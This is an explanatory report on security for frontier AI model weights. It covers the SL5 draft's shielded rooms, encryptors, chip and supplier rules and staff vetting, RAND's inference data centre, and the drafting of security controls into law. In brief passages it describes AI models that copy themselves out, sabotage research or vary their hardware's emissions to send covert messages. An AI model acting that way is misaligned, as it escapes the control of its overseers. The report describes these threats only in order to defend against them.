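A company can change its code review rules within weeks, but it needs years to construct a shielded building, get new security features into a chip or set up a serious vetting programme. If it starts only when a model needs these protections, they will be ready long after the model is. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore starts with the measures that take longest. As updated in June 2026, it contains 43 controls from ten of the NIST catalogue's families.

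The task force behind the draft began in March 2025. It wants American AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements list security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, with a note that being listed doesn't imply agreement with everything in the text. A regulator can treat the draft as a well-informed proposal, but not as one the industry has accepted.

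### The attacker and the company

The draft assumes an attacker in OC5, RAND's strongest class, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion for one operation. The target is the company described earlier, which uses its best model internally to automate AI research. The company may earn more by using the model for research than by serving customers with it, so it could accept a network that no customer can reach.

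The attacker may also want to do damage. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart, who leads the task force, argued that sabotage becomes more attractive as competitors catch up with each other. A state with an equally good model has little reason to steal one, but if AI research is accelerating, delaying a rival by a few weeks might put it permanently behind. Nobody can test this forecast yet, but it already affects construction, because the draft applies a different subset of the building rules depending on whether the company fears only theft or sabotage as well.

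Thiergart and colleagues also regard AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage research as a kind of insider. They expect most defences against states to help against such models, but the draft has no measures designed specifically for them.

### Rooms built for secrets

The protected network has no outside connections. It can include several data centres and offices, but every machine on it, and every desk from which someone can use it, must be inside a "Red Zone". Red Zones follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the American rules for rooms where people handle intelligence secrets.

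| Feature | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Enclosure | Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, including where pipes and air ducts pass through |
| Sound | Enough insulation to stop eavesdropping through the walls (Sound Group 3 or 4 in the American rules) |
| Windows | None, unless a safety code demands them; those must not open and must block radio and light |
| Alarms | Sensors at every entry point and motion detection inside |
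| Response to an alarm | Within 5 minutes if secrets are accessible in the room, or 15 if they are locked in approved containers |
| Devices | No wireless equipment, cameras, microphones or video conferencing |

A company cannot lock model weights in a container while they are on a running server, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply to a working data centre. Guards would then have to be close by at all hours, which affects where the company can build.

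TEMPEST is the American government's name for the problem of stray signals from electronic equipment and the measures against it. The draft requires radio shielding around each Red Zone and equipment that smooths the power supply. The current a computer draws depends on what it is calculating, so without smoothing, a spy who measures the supply line outside the building might learn something about the work inside.

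The shielded racks described earlier add a second layer. The attenuation of two shields roughly adds up in decibels, so a room providing 60 decibels and a rack providing 40 would together weaken a signal by about 100. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the racks need the full 100 decibels on their own. A weaker rack would be cheaper, but the room's shielding doesn't protect against a receiver smuggled inside it. The racks are also meant to guard against an AI model that deliberately varies its machine's emissions to send a message.

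A specification that relies on ICD 705 needs to list which rules apply and which edition of the technical specifications to use. The draft calls for "an applicable subset" of the rules but doesn't list them. It cites version 1.5 of the technical specifications, from March 2020, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued version 1.5.1 in July 2021.

The bigger gap is that the draft lets the company approve its own room, whereas the government accredits rooms that hold government secrets. The company's chief security officer or site security manager gives the approval, and this person's employer has to pay for any repairs. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

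### Links between sites

The two encryptors from different suppliers that protect each link between sites follow an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two". Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of knowing a usable flaw in either device. If the flaws are independent, the chance of getting through both is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

or 1 per cent. If both manufacturers bought the same chip or used the same software library, the chance could stay near 10 per cent. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers and doesn't mention shared parts inside the devices, so a drafter should add a rule about them.

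Two devices in a row also interrupt the link more often than one, because each is meant to stop all traffic when something goes wrong rather than send it unencrypted. If each is out of order 0.1 per cent of the time, one device interrupts the link for about nine hours a year and two for about 17. The draft also leaves open how to provide backups without weakening the protection.

Traffic from a weight enclave also needs a protected conduit with alarms whenever it leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. Ordinary rules for secret facilities require such a conduit only for unencrypted traffic. A company can run one between neighbouring buildings, but hardly between cities.

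The doubt about whether long-distance links can resist the most capable states matters most for training across several sites, since the draft lets weight enclaves exchange large amounts of data only by courier. The amount of data wouldn't be the main obstacle. A full set of updates for a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits in a briefcase. The obstacle is the delay. If a training run adjusts the model every ten seconds and the courier comes once a day, each site makes

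$$\frac{86{,}400}{10} = 8{,}640$$

adjustments without knowing what the others have learned. Training methods would have to tolerate that much drift.

Putting the whole run in one place avoids the problem but gives a saboteur a single target. It also doesn't remove the need for long links, because the researchers may work elsewhere. In her talk, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert, where the data centres are. The draft lets them work from a protected office in a city such as San Francisco, but the office would connect to the data centre over the same kind of link whose security is in doubt. The outbound bandwidth cap should keep the weights from leaving over that link, but research results and code would still travel over it.

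### Chips and suppliers

Besides the protected keys and memory described earlier, the draft calls for AI chips whose computing cores and memory resist physical attack. A chip might, for example, detect that someone is opening it and erase its secrets, but Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment.

The chip's buyer has to ask for these features early, because engineers must include them before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. No later update can add a missing circuit. The draft therefore requires companies to write the features into their purchase contracts and reserve the right to test chips before accepting them. This works only if the manufacturer agrees, and Nvidia's design still depends on ordinary processors, a dependence the draft is meant to end.

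Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other safeguard, so the draft extends anti-tampering measures to the factory. It also calls for companies to inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Testing a sample is unlikely to expose a careful attacker. If ten chips in a delivery of 100,000 contained a backdoor, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one, and the test might still miss the fault.

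Companies would keep a list of their suppliers ranked by importance, assess each one continuously and require subcontractors to follow the same rules. Much of this part of the draft refers to NIST's guide to supply-chain risk, SP 800-161. The draft leaves the company to decide how often to review suppliers, which parts need more than one source and which parts it should develop itself. An enforceable rule would have to specify these things. Thiergart and colleagues accept other precautions in place of the required multiple sources where the market offers too few suppliers.

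### Five levels of staff vetting

The draft assigns every post in the company to one of five sensitivity levels.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations that come with the post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Baseline checks at level 1, with periodic criminal record checks and account audits at both | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
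| 4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
| 5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians of weights, restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modelled on the form the American government uses for security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. It can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant's former colleague works for a foreign spy agency.

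Any screening also flags innocent people. Suppose 5,000 employees include five foreign agents, and screening flags 80 per cent of agents and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag four agents and about 250 innocent people. With 50 custodians, the same error rate would produce two or three false alarms, few enough for investigators to examine each case properly. Intensive vetting therefore works best for a small number of posts.

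One of the draft's rules makes it hard to keep that number small. Only people at level 5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. But every place from which someone can use the protected network is in a Red Zone, so an ordinary researcher in the San Francisco office would need either the vetting meant for custodians of the weights or a custodian to escort them all day. The June edition of the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* repeats this rule. A workable specification would probably need an intermediate zone, where people vetted to level 3 or 4 could use the network under supervision but couldn't touch the machines that hold the weights.

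The June edition changes the vetting itself. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two routes, both still in development. In one, the government investigates staff and decides whom to clear, which gives the strongest assurance but might need new laws. In the other, the company applies the five levels on its own. The task force has not settled whether the private route can ever be enough.

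Thiergart said in 2025 that the US government's clearance process was too slow for AI companies, and that many of their technical staff, some of them hard to replace, weren't American citizens. A rule that admitted only cleared citizens could remove some of the people who know how to secure the system. The draft has no settled method for vetting foreign staff or offices abroad to an equivalent standard.

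### A data centre for models that serve users

In the same talk, Thiergart asked whether a company could still run a model for users at SL5 or would have to close it off completely. RAND's August 2026 design for secure data centres for inference (running a trained model to respond to requests) provides an answer for a small group of users.

| | SL5 draft | RAND's design |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
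| Intended users | The company's staff | National security bodies, emergency responders, pilot projects |
| Outside connections | None | Few, with one-way links |
| Software | Signed, but researchers keep changing it | Fixed |

RAND divides the facility into strictly separated parts. One might receive requests while another holds the weights, so an intruder who takes over the first still has to cross a boundary. Some of these boundaries have data diodes, which typically consist of a light source at one end of a fibre and a detector at the other, so the receiving side cannot reply. A service needs at least one link in for requests and one out for answers. An attacker who sends malicious code through the inbound link gets no response over it, which makes it hard to explore the system step by step. Data could still leak through the outbound link, so that link needs a bandwidth cap.

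RAND wants formal verification, or mathematical proof, to include the protocols that carry data between the parts. A proof can establish that a protocol obeys a stated rule, such as rejecting any message of the wrong length, for every possible input. Testing can do this only for the smallest components, because even a single 64-bit number has $2^{64}$ possible values, and trying a billion per second would take about 585 years. However, a proof covers only the rule the engineers wrote down, assumes that the hardware works as described, and can't establish whether guards are honest. Formal verification is also practical only for small and simple systems, which is one reason RAND limits the facility to the features it needs.

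Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reach a similar design by asking which losses the owner can't accept before considering particular attacks. Comer works at RAND. Their facility has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, and it can tolerate delays and interruptions. Those delays and interruptions would make it unsuitable for some users, such as an emergency service that needs an answer at once. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre brings only limited improvement.

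The main benefit of writing RAND's design into a specification is that inspectors have much less to check. They can compare the facility with its approved state at any time because its software never changes, whereas a research network changes every day. But securing the inference centre doesn't stop a spy from copying the model earlier, during training. A government that wants to protect the model throughout its life therefore also needs something like the SL5 draft.

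### Cost and lead time

Good cost figures are scarce. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), by a facilities security manager at Honeywell, puts the cost of a room built to ICD 705 at several times that of a traditional office. That figure is for offices and laboratories, and the ratio for a data centre may differ considerably because computers account for much of its cost.

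Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale secure AI facilities in the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. The estimate doesn't separate the extra cost of security from what data centres of that size would cost anyway, so a regulator can't use it to work out how much an SL5 rule would add. It is even less certain how much research time would be lost, though Thiergart considers the strict compartments typical of American secret programmes prohibitively expensive for AI companies.

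Building takes time even for a wealthy company. In January 2025, the American intelligence director ordered all existing rooms of this type in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. AI companies that start now would compete with the defence industry for specialised builders and slow-to-deliver parts in the same years that the task force hopes to have its first facilities ready. Although the standard is incomplete, the task force is already building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

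A regulator can set staged deadlines to allow for the lead time. It could require a company first to submit a site plan and write the required chip features into its contracts, then to complete one protected room, and only later to move its models. The early stages cost relatively little, and they let the company still reach SL5 if its models turn out to need it.

### What only a government can supply

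Some of the strongest measures are beyond any company's reach.

| Need | What a company can do alone | What the American government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy staff | Private checks and interviews | Official investigations and clearances |
| Encryption between sites | Two commercial encryptors | NSA "Type 1" encryptors, available only to government and its contractors |
| Warning of attacks | Its own monitoring | Secret intelligence about foreign operations |
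| Trustworthy chips | Contracts, inspections and tests | Access to vetted chip suppliers and to anti-tampering methods it has kept to itself |
| Realistic tests | Commercial security testers | Teams from the NSA, CIA and military that use secret software flaws and break-ins |
| Approval of buildings | Its own security officer | Independent accreditation |

Companies may not need every item in the last column. For instance, the task force hasn't decided whether they need Type 1 encryptors. Intelligence is harder to replace, because a company can't discover on its own that a foreign service has just recruited one of its suppliers. But the government can pass on a secret warning only if someone at the company has clearance to receive it.

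Governments can also help in ways that don't involve secret information. NIST has drafted an analysis of the main threats to AI data centres, with possible solutions. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the government map the data centres' supply chains, discourage the use of Chinese components and bring the relevant sites under a planned rule on reporting cyber incidents.

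### The case for a national effort

Nevo goes further and proposes a national programme, led from the White House, to make SL5 available within two to three years. Nevo argues that companies won't pay for enough security themselves because they bear only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model so that it can exploit it in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't fall. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't. As evidence, Nevo cites a version of Google DeepMind's safety framework in which the company promised only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

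The programme would begin with research. Government agencies would help audit AI companies' software, fund tamper-resistant hardware and develop vetting methods. The second step would be small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. These could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training. The last step would be full-scale data centres that the government owns and runs together with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. Nevo stresses that having these tools available doesn't oblige anyone to use them, so the programme needn't slow AI development.

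The first objection is that taxpayers would pay to protect the property of very rich companies. Nevo's argument about wider harm justifies covering some of the cost with public money, but not all of it, since the companies benefit too. The government could charge rent for its facilities. Thiergart has suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given security level, which would leave the companies to pay for more of the security themselves.

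Secrecy is a more awkward problem. If intelligence agencies test a company's defences with secret methods, the company can't publish the results, and customers and foreign governments have to take its word that it passed. Other developers can't learn from its mistakes, whereas they could learn from the reports on the test-environment incidents of 2026. A partial answer might be to follow ICD 705, whose rules for rooms that hold secrets are public. A government could likewise publish its requirements and classify only the weaknesses it finds.

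Vetting requires employees to disclose their past, report foreign friends and relatives, and accept close monitoring at work. NIST warns in its catalogue that using personnel records to look for insider threats can raise significant privacy concerns, and advises companies to involve lawyers. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where many of the companies are based. Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. Any exception should cover only the few posts with access to the most sensitive systems, and people who fail vetting should have a right of appeal, because many of them will be innocent.

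Nevo's proposal does least to address the objection about state influence over companies. A government that owns the building, decides who gets clearance and tests the defences could also pressure the company or take the model. It could remove an inconvenient researcher by withdrawing their clearance without giving reasons. Key splitting, described earlier for pairs of employees, could reduce the risk if the company and the government each held one share of the key, so that neither could decrypt the stored weights alone. But a government could still compel the company to hand over its share.

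These objections apply mainly to full-scale facilities under government ownership. They are much weaker against better hardware, voluntary tests or warnings about foreign operations, all of which leave the company in charge of its model. A small pilot data centre would come next, and would let the government measure the cost of SL5 before anyone commits tens of billions of dollars.

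## Writing a control as a legal requirement

A government that knows which controls it wants still has to write them into rules that companies can follow and courts can enforce. A rule can state a broad aim, require a specific result, require a specific measure, or require the company to make its own plan. The choice determines who works out the details and how much the regulator has to know.

### Four forms of requirement

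A law can tell motorists to "drive at a reasonable speed", which is a principle-based requirement, or forbid them to exceed 70 miles per hour, which is a prescriptive one. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *From Principles to Rules* to introduce the problem of regulating frontier AI. If the law applies to a haulage company with hundreds of drivers, two more forms become possible. An outcome-based requirement could set a maximum number of accidents per million miles and let the company choose between training, slower lorries and shorter shifts. A management-based requirement could make the company write, follow and disclose a plan for controlling speed.

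Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a spectrum from abstract principles to specific rules. They note that scholars disagree about whether outcome-based and management-based regulation are just other names for principle-based regulation. The two require different work from an inspector, who compares a document with what the company does under management-based regulation, but measures a result under outcome-based regulation and may never open the document. Coglianese and Lazer summed up the management-based idea in the subtitle of a 2003 article, *Prescribing Private Management to Achieve Public Goals*.

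| Form | What the regulator must know | What an inspector must be able to check | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle-based | Enough about good practice to judge each company's answer | Whether the company's choices were reasonable | New risks, few companies, an expert regulator |
| Outcome-based | Which result would protect the public well enough | The result itself, before any disaster | Companies that differ widely but share a measurable goal |
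| Prescriptive | Which measure works for every company covered | Whether the measure is there and correctly set | Similar companies and settled good practice |
| Management-based | What a sound plan has to contain | Whether the plan is complete and staff follow it | Risks that the company understands better than the regulator does |

Outcome-based rules are difficult to apply to security, despite their appeal, because security outcomes are hard to measure. A company can't demonstrate that nobody will steal its weights the way a car manufacturer can crash a car and measure the damage. The drafter therefore has to find a substitute that can be measured now, such as how long it would take to move a copy of the weights out of the building.

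Prescriptive rules avoid this difficulty, but the regulator has to choose the right measure. Such rules often cover harmless cases and miss dangerous ones, just as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is too high in fog and needlessly low on an empty road. Companies are also tempted to do only what the wording requires. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which cars ran cleaner during official tests than on the road.

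### How specific to be at the start

Schuett and colleagues suggest deciding separately how specific a requirement should be and who should write the details. A requirement can be more specific if experts understand the risk and know which behaviour reduces it. It should also be more specific if companies need legal certainty, or if their interests differ from the public's. The details should come from whoever has the expertise, can update them quickly and has no reason to make them too weak or too strict. A legislature usually takes the longest to change a text, but a standards body can also be slow if all its members have to agree.

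Schuett and colleagues apply these tests to nine safety practices and place security controls near the middle of the spectrum. Security depends heavily on how a company implements it, and nobody knows how feasible some AI-specific attacks are. Both are reasons to avoid detailed rules. But national security specialists have long experience with sophisticated attackers, and RAND's 2024 study had already shown that experts could draft fairly detailed guidance.

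For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with high-level principles, closely overseeing how developers follow them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Rules would become more specific as good practice emerges. Their advice assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues say more specific rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

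Some of the assumptions behind this advice now look doubtful for basic security controls. RAND has since published detailed controls for SL3, and regulators don't need developers to invent two-person approval or short-lived credentials. The advice also requires the most judgment from regulators at the beginning, when they have the least expertise. An ordinary auditor can check whether two people approved each access to the weights, but only a specialist can judge whether a company's protection against a foreign state is "appropriate".

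The advice remains sound where nobody yet knows what works, as with screening training data for hidden attacks and much of SL5. A detailed rule in these areas could commit every company to a method that turns out to be useless. A drafter can therefore prescribe the basic controls now and use more flexible forms for the rest.

### One control in four drafts

The outbound bandwidth limit shows what each form means in practice. All four drafts below are meant to keep an intruder from sending the weights out over the network. The wordings and numbers are illustrative.

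| Form | Draft |
|---|---|
| Principle-based | A developer shall take appropriate measures to prevent model weights from leaving its systems without authorisation. |
| Outcome-based | An intruder who controls every computer inside the protected system must need at least 180 days to send out a full copy of the weights over all network connections combined. |
| Prescriptive | A hardware device shall limit the total outbound traffic of any system that holds covered weights to 32 kilobytes per second. |
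| Management-based | A developer shall write a plan for limiting outbound data, submit it to the regulator, publish a summary, follow the plan, test it every three months and revise it at least once a year. |

Under the principle-based draft, one company might install a hardware limit and another might only set an alarm for large transfers. An inspector would read each company's reasons and compare its measures with those of its competitors. To comply on paper, a company could hire a consultant to write that its existing alarms are appropriate, and the regulator would then have to prove that they aren't. The wording could remain unchanged for decades, but the meaning of "appropriate" would change with the technology, so a company could fall out of compliance without noticing.

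The outcome-based draft would require the company to find every exit, estimate how far a thief could compress the weights, and set its limits accordingly. An inspector would check the calculation, then time an attempt to send a large test file out from inside. A company could cheat most easily by choosing convenient assumptions. Assuming that a thief can't compress the weights, for example, would allow a much higher cap. The company could also leave a backup line off its list of exits. The 180 days leave a margin over the four months by which open models recently trailed the frontier, so the figure would need to change if that gap did. The approach would fail if a much smaller file, such as a distilled version of the model, became nearly as valuable to a thief.

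The prescriptive draft is the easiest to follow and to inspect. The company buys a device and sets its limit, and the inspector reads the setting and measures the traffic. However, an administrator could raise the limit as soon as the inspector left, citing maintenance, so the inspector would also need a record of every change to the setting. This draft would also go out of date fastest. The cap suits a one-terabyte model, but an attacker could copy out a model a quarter of that size in about three months, which is too short. A model ten times as large would take ten years, so the rule would restrict the company far more than necessary.

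Under the management-based draft, the company would list its systems and exits, choose a limit, explain the choice and name the person responsible. An inspector would compare the plan with the actual machines, read the test results and ask staff what they do when a test fails. A company could comply on paper by writing an excellent plan that nobody follows, or a modest one that requires nothing new. The duty to plan would rarely need updating, but the plan itself could soon be wrong if the company opened a new data centre. The draft should therefore require the company to revise its plan whenever it adds an exit or a new kind of model.

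These forms mostly have different weaknesses, so combining them can compensate for many of the gaps. A good combined rule would use the 180-day requirement as its core and add a prescriptive minimum requiring the limit to be in hardware that the protected servers can't reconfigure. The plan would give the inspector the company's assumptions in writing. A general duty to prevent theft would cover routes that the drafter overlooked, such as portable drives. This duty should carry lighter penalties than the specific ones, because a company can't know in advance exactly what the general duty requires.

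### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health care security

Other dangerous industries have had such rules for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares American security regimes for sectors that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Its text counts seven regimes, though its table lists eight. The study classifies requirements a little differently, with "risk-informed" standards in place of management-based ones. Risk-informed standards become stricter as the risk rises, and a drafter can combine this feature with any of the four forms.

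Mitch and colleagues found four elements that a regime needs if companies are to comply:

- a leading body with legal authority, money and expertise
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify that companies meet them
- penalties or rewards that make compliance worthwhile.

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps appeared. In the electricity sector, for example, an industry body ran voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The body asked for stronger legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005.

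Enforcement is the strongest element of nuclear power regulation. An operator can't run a plant without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can change, suspend or revoke it. The Commission also uses operators' reports to direct its inspections towards plants with repeated or serious problems.

According to Schuett and colleagues, the nuclear regulator began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the old rules had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and still seemed too burdensome. That history mainly concerns accidents rather than theft. The regulator also started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology first, whereas in AI the companies know more than regulators. The nuclear case shows that an experienced regulator can relax its rules, but it only weakly supports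 starting with principles in AI.

The programme for high-risk chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, specified outcomes. It covered sites that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals and set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each site assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan for the government to review. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a university laboratory. Requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, where locks and access checks on one building would protect the chemicals better.

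The government's auditors worked with individual sites on their plans, and a site that couldn't meet a requirement in the usual way could propose an alternative. But an independent review published in 2020 found that the government had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for the programme in more than ten years, and some companies no longer considered it relevant. Even flexible standards therefore need upkeep, because companies need current guidance on how to meet them. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

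A drafter who copies this approach has to decide whether the regulator may reject a plan because a particular measure is missing. Without that power, the regulator has to show that a plan's measures fail as a whole, and a company can defend almost any combination as good enough. But the power also lets officials turn a flexible standard into a list of the measures they prefer. The fairest solution is probably a short public list of measures that every plan must include, with companies free to choose the rest. For model weights, the list could include a register of copies, two-person approval and a hardware limit on outbound data.

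HIPAA, the American law on patient data, shows what happens when a regime has too few inspectors. It combines prescriptive rules with duties to assess risks and achieve results. It covers more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 and was at one point only 60, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. In the early years, the government mostly relied on organisations to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Small providers also struggled with the required risk assessments, because they had few security specialists and found the rules complicated.

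The Department of Defense also let military contractors declare their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules, and audits in 2019 found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts. So self-assessment failed under both the mixed rules of health care and the more prescriptive rules of defence, and writing the rules in a different form would not have removed the need to check compliance.

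Frontier AI is easier to oversee than health care in one respect, because few companies build the most capable models. If a rule covered 12 developers, a regulator with 60 investigators could assign five to each. They could read every plan closely and challenge its assumptions, which makes outcome-based and management-based rules more practical than they are for a million clinics. This advantage would disappear if the rule also covered every business that adapts a model for its own use.

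Mitch and colleagues favour combining different forms of requirement. Under their strictest option for AI, Congress would pass a law setting prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements for developers of high-risk models. Developers would submit security plans for approval. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to bring the highest security and the best compliance, but also the heaviest burden on industry.

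These expectations are informed judgements rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues could not say which kind of regime protects best because there was too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. They know more about whether companies complied than about whether compliance stopped attackers. They also looked mainly at the United States and interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Their evidence is strongest on what makes regimes fail, because auditors documented the missing staff, old guidance and false declarations.

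### How a specific rule can keep up with the technology

A rule can contain exact numbers without fixing them for decades if the drafter puts each part of the rule where the right people can change it. A drafter could divide the bandwidth rule as follows.

| Where the text stands | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The duty to limit how fast data can leave systems that hold covered weights | The legislature |
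| Public annex | The 180 days, the compression to assume and how to count exits | The regulator, after consultation |
| Named standard | How to test the limit and the grade of hardware | A standards body, with the regulator adopting each new edition |
| Confidential annex | The traffic patterns that must trigger an alarm | The regulator, with security agencies |

The duty in the law should be broad enough to still apply when technology changes, but narrow enough that the regulator can't use the annex to regulate something else. "Developers shall be secure" would let officials write almost any rule, while a duty about data leaving systems that hold weights would restrict them to that subject. The regulator should also have to publish its reasons for a new limit and give companies time to adjust, since a company that has just bought equipment to meet the old limit can't replace it immediately.

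Legislators can refer to a named standard instead of writing technical text themselves, but only if a suitable standard exists. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) noted that AI had no equivalent of NIST's catalogue of about 1,000 cybersecurity controls, and recommended that NIST or an industry body write one. RAND's SL3 controls and the draft SL5 overlay now fill part of the gap, though neither is an official standard.

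A law that refers to a technical standard should name a particular edition. If it refers to whatever edition is current, the standards body can change a company's legal duties without any public authority's agreement. That would be risky where the regulated companies dominate the body. In the electricity sector, a government review found that the industry's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommended. But a named edition goes out of date, so somebody has to be responsible for adopting the next one.

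European law has a less strict way of referring to standards, called a presumption of conformity. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement. The standard is voluntary, so a company may use a different method if it can show that the method satisfies the law. This gives cautious companies certainty without forcing inventive ones to use old technology.

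Catalogues that leave blanks in their controls let a regulator make smaller adjustments. Where the SL5 draft leaves open how often to test whether data can get out, a regulator could enter "every 90 days" for SL3 and "every 30 days" for SL4, and change either figure without touching the rest of the control. The regulator should fill in the values that determine how strong the protection is and leave the others to the company, because filling in every blank would mean setting details such as screen-lock times for companies whose work it doesn't know.

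A rule can also accept an equivalent measure if the company proves that it works as well. The payment card industry's standard contains detailed requirements for networks and testing, but a business that has trouble meeting one of them may use another method if it can demonstrate that the method achieves the same security objective. For the bandwidth rule, a developer with a busy public service might be unable to meet the 180 days and might offer stronger isolation and faster detection instead. The company should have to prove that the alternative works as well before relying on it, and the approval should expire after a year or two. Otherwise, exceptions would gradually become normal, and each company would have its own standard.

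The chemical programme's neglected guidance is a good argument for fixed review dates. A law could require the regulator to review the annex every 12 months, and sooner if someone publishes a much better way to compress weights or an intruder defeats a control. The regulator should have to publish its decision even if the annex stays the same, so outsiders can see whether the review took place.

If the regulator misses the deadline for a review, the 180-day limit should stay in force until a new one replaces it. If the limit lapsed instead, companies would have none to meet, and those that opposed the rule would have a reason to delay the review. An expiry date for the whole law, like the one that ended the chemical programme, is even riskier, because companies may postpone constructing an expensive building if they expect the duty to end before they finish it.

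Attackers can read public rules too. Most of the bandwidth rule could be public without helping them much, since knowing that copying takes 180 days doesn't make it faster. Publishing alarm thresholds would help them more. If a rule stated that an alarm must sound when a server sends out ten gigabytes in a day, an intruder would send nine to avoid setting it off. A confidential annex can contain such values, along with weaknesses that intelligence agencies have found and don't want to reveal.

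Confidential rules are harder to challenge and easier to abuse than public ones, so a confidential annex should only supply details for duties already in the public law. Someone outside the regulator, such as a parliamentary committee with access to secrets, should check periodically that the annex still needs to be confidential. Some company staff would need clearance to read it, and courts would need a way to examine it in private.

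## What European and United States rules have specified so far

European Union law requires developers to secure their most capable models, and a voluntary code lists measures for doing so. In the United States, Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. American requirements are spread across export rules, defence contracts, an executive order and state laws. Most of these texts require a company to have security or to describe it, and few specify how strong it must be.

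### The European Union's general duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a model currently falls into this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, as with GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It must also ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

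This requirement is principle-based, and the article names no attacker, measure or standard. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is more concrete. It lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft among the threats, and suggests protecting weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with technical, operational and physical controls. But a recital only helps courts interpret the law and creates no duty. If a company guarded its weights well and its algorithms badly, a regulator would have to argue that its overall protection was not "adequate".

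The threshold of $10^{25}$ operations may soon cover far more companies than the drafters of the EU's code of practice expected. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

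California's threshold, $10^{26}$ operations, is ten times as high. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a tenfold fall takes

$$8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27\ \text{months},$$

so the gap between the two thresholds is worth a little over two years of progress. Measures designed for 15 wealthy companies may be too demanding for the hundredth. The experts urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider capability as well as compute, and let providers contest their classification quickly.

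### The Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way of meeting the duty. The European Commission published the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in July 2025, nine months after appointing them. Signing is voluntary, and developers that don't sign can show by other means that they comply with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date from which new models had to comply, and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support, while Meta refused to sign.

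The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for official European standards, so CSET overstated the Code's effect when it wrote that signing brings this presumption. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore still find a signatory in breach of the Act.

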